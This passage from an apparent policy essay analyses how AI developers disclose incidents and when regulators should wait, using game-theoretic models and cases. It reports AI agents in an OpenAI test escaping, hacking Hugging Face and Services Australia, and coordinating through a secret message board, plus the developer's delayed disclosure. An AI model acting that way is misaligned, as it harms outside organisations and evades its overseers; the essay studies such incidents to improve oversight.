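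OpenAI may have learned more in the eighteen days between the two statements, used the word "credentials" in different senses, or been careless or evasive the first time. "We found no evidence" can also be literally true after an incomplete search. A government that treated the email as final would have had the wrong information. The case therefore supports asking again when the developer is still learning, whatever its motives.

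Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. It had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, which he credited to monitoring that now follows training runs in real time. Public embarrassment, the new monitoring and the prospect of a reporting law could all have contributed to the drop from 29 days to two. OpenAI says it would support mandatory disclosure.

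### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack against it, in a blog post that did not identify OpenAI as the source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's account of its own role was public by 22 July. By the end of July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had affected more outside organisations and services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

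A victim with its own records is a useful second informant, because it knows part of what happened and is unlikely to want the same false story as the developer. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could no longer keep it secret. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI didn't mention it until at least four weeks after recording it. This difference fits the theory, but the incidents differed in seriousness too, and one pair of cases isn't enough to establish that the second informant made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner.

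On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the attack the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them for the analysis but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The two organisations concentrated on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. OpenAI's report also covered what happened before the attack and in the days after it.

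Outsiders can compare the two reports where they overlap. For the remaining period, including the days after the attack, they have to rely on OpenAI's account and whatever Hugging Face can add. One of OpenAI's main findings was that it didn't know during the attack that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. To test a claim like that, an independent investigator would need to see the company's internal alerts and messages as well as the agents' logs.

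The limit on dates doesn't show OpenAI's motive. OpenAI may have wanted to keep outsiders from examining its own response, or it may have wanted a quick answer about the week when most of the important events happened. The growing list of affected organisations is just as ambiguous, since a company would keep adding to it whether it was still finding victims or releasing their names gradually. A regulator who wanted a real second report would choose the period under investigation herself.

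### The value of waiting in the debate over AI laws

Both sides in the debate over AI legislation appeal to the value of waiting. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A government that holds back a law keeps the right to pass a better one once it knows more. He points out that American officials already have many tools, including consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He argues that if the worry is existential risk, detection matters more than prevention.

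Winter and Bullock also want to avoid strict rules for now, but they think governments should spend heavily on preparing to regulate. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test systems takes years, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger would probably start too late. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) gives top priority to whistleblower protections, reporting requirements and transparency rules.

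Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the government is to learn of a danger in time. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI has a 50% chance of proving dangerous. A law would do society 4 units of harm. If AI is dangerous, the law would prevent 10 units of harm if passed now and 8 if passed in a year.

- Passing the law now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1.
- If the truth always came out within the year, the government could wait and pass the law only if needed, which would be worth 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2.
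- If a real danger came to light only with probability q, waiting would be worth 2q.

Waiting is therefore better only if q is above one half. As with approving a new product, waiting also loses much of its value if the step is easy to undo. So Rinehart's argument depends on laws being hard to reverse, and Winter and Bullock say they often are.

Rinehart writes about waiting to see where problems arise, which assumes that q is high and mostly independent of what developers do. That is reasonable for harms that people notice themselves, such as a faulty product, but less so for a break-in that might stay secret unless the developer reports it. The existing tools he points to might raise q, but officials would mostly use them after a problem had become known.

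Winter and Bullock's proposal is largely meant to raise q, but reporting requirements and transparency rules still depend on what developers say. The models suggest that such rules will produce coarse or selective reports unless officials can also test the systems, punish false claims or hear from someone else. Whistleblower protection and a supply of outside evaluations each meet part of this need. Bullock mentions outside evaluations further down the list, but the models suggest they belong nearer the top.

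A developer that dislikes regulation is also a sender that wants late action. By the logic of the timing model, it would reveal a danger only when it was ready for a law. The government would get the information it was waiting for, but with less time to use it. Bullock concedes that he can't promise governments won't misuse their new powers. If developers expect each report to bring a strict law closer, they have more reason to hold reports back. A credible promise not to regulate too early might therefore improve developers' reports as well as reassure their supporters.

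MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a more demanding way to keep options open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wants governments to build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. It expects they would probably have to use it. The monitoring would make governments less dependent on developers' reports if it worked without the developers' cooperation. Winter and Bullock consider policies such as an international ban unwise, and politically unrealistic in the near future.

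### What a delay gives up

Delaying an AI system has drawbacks even when the delay produces better information. Winter and Bullock think regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution, and they add that powerful AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic. If a delay lowers the regulator's payoff for reasons like these, she will wait less often, and developers will know it. In the inspection example, if her loss from waiting rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the share of dangerous products whose makers lie would rise from 21 per cent to 44 per cent.

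A delay that hurts only the developer can make its reports more honest. In the repair game, the maker of an irreparable product stopped pretending it could be repaired when waiting for the second question hurt the maker enough. So a regulator should consider who a delay hurts as well as how long it lasts.

Rivals complicate this. Commey studies a system that could help both attackers and defenders, and assumes that each group may find a substitute while the developer withholds the system. In the model's baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one, and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After a year of restriction, about 61 per cent of the attackers would have an equivalent system but only 50 per cent of the defenders, so the restriction would hold back the defenders for longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

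These rates are illustrative, not estimates, and Commey stresses that they don't settle whether release is better. Less skilled attackers may have no substitute, so a restriction could stop them almost completely. Each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions. The model also takes the system's capabilities as known. A regulator who has to learn about them from the developer would need to add the value of a better report to Commey's calculation.

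Developers can also move elsewhere, or skip a market whose regulator keeps them waiting. Winter and Bullock expect AI research to continue in authoritarian states whatever democracies do. The threat of leaving weakens a regulator's power to wait, just as letting an applicant pause its tests without losing its application does. The more a developer wants to sell in a market, the less this threat weakens the regulator, so the regulator of a large market such as the EU can probably insist on more answers than the regulator of a small one.

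The remaining reports may look more honest if the companies that leave are mainly those with something to hide, though people in the regulator's country could still face the danger from abroad. If careful developers leave because they expect the longest questioning, the regulator loses her best reports. She could reduce that risk by asking every developer the same opening questions and asking long follow-ups only when her own tests or another informant contradicts an answer.
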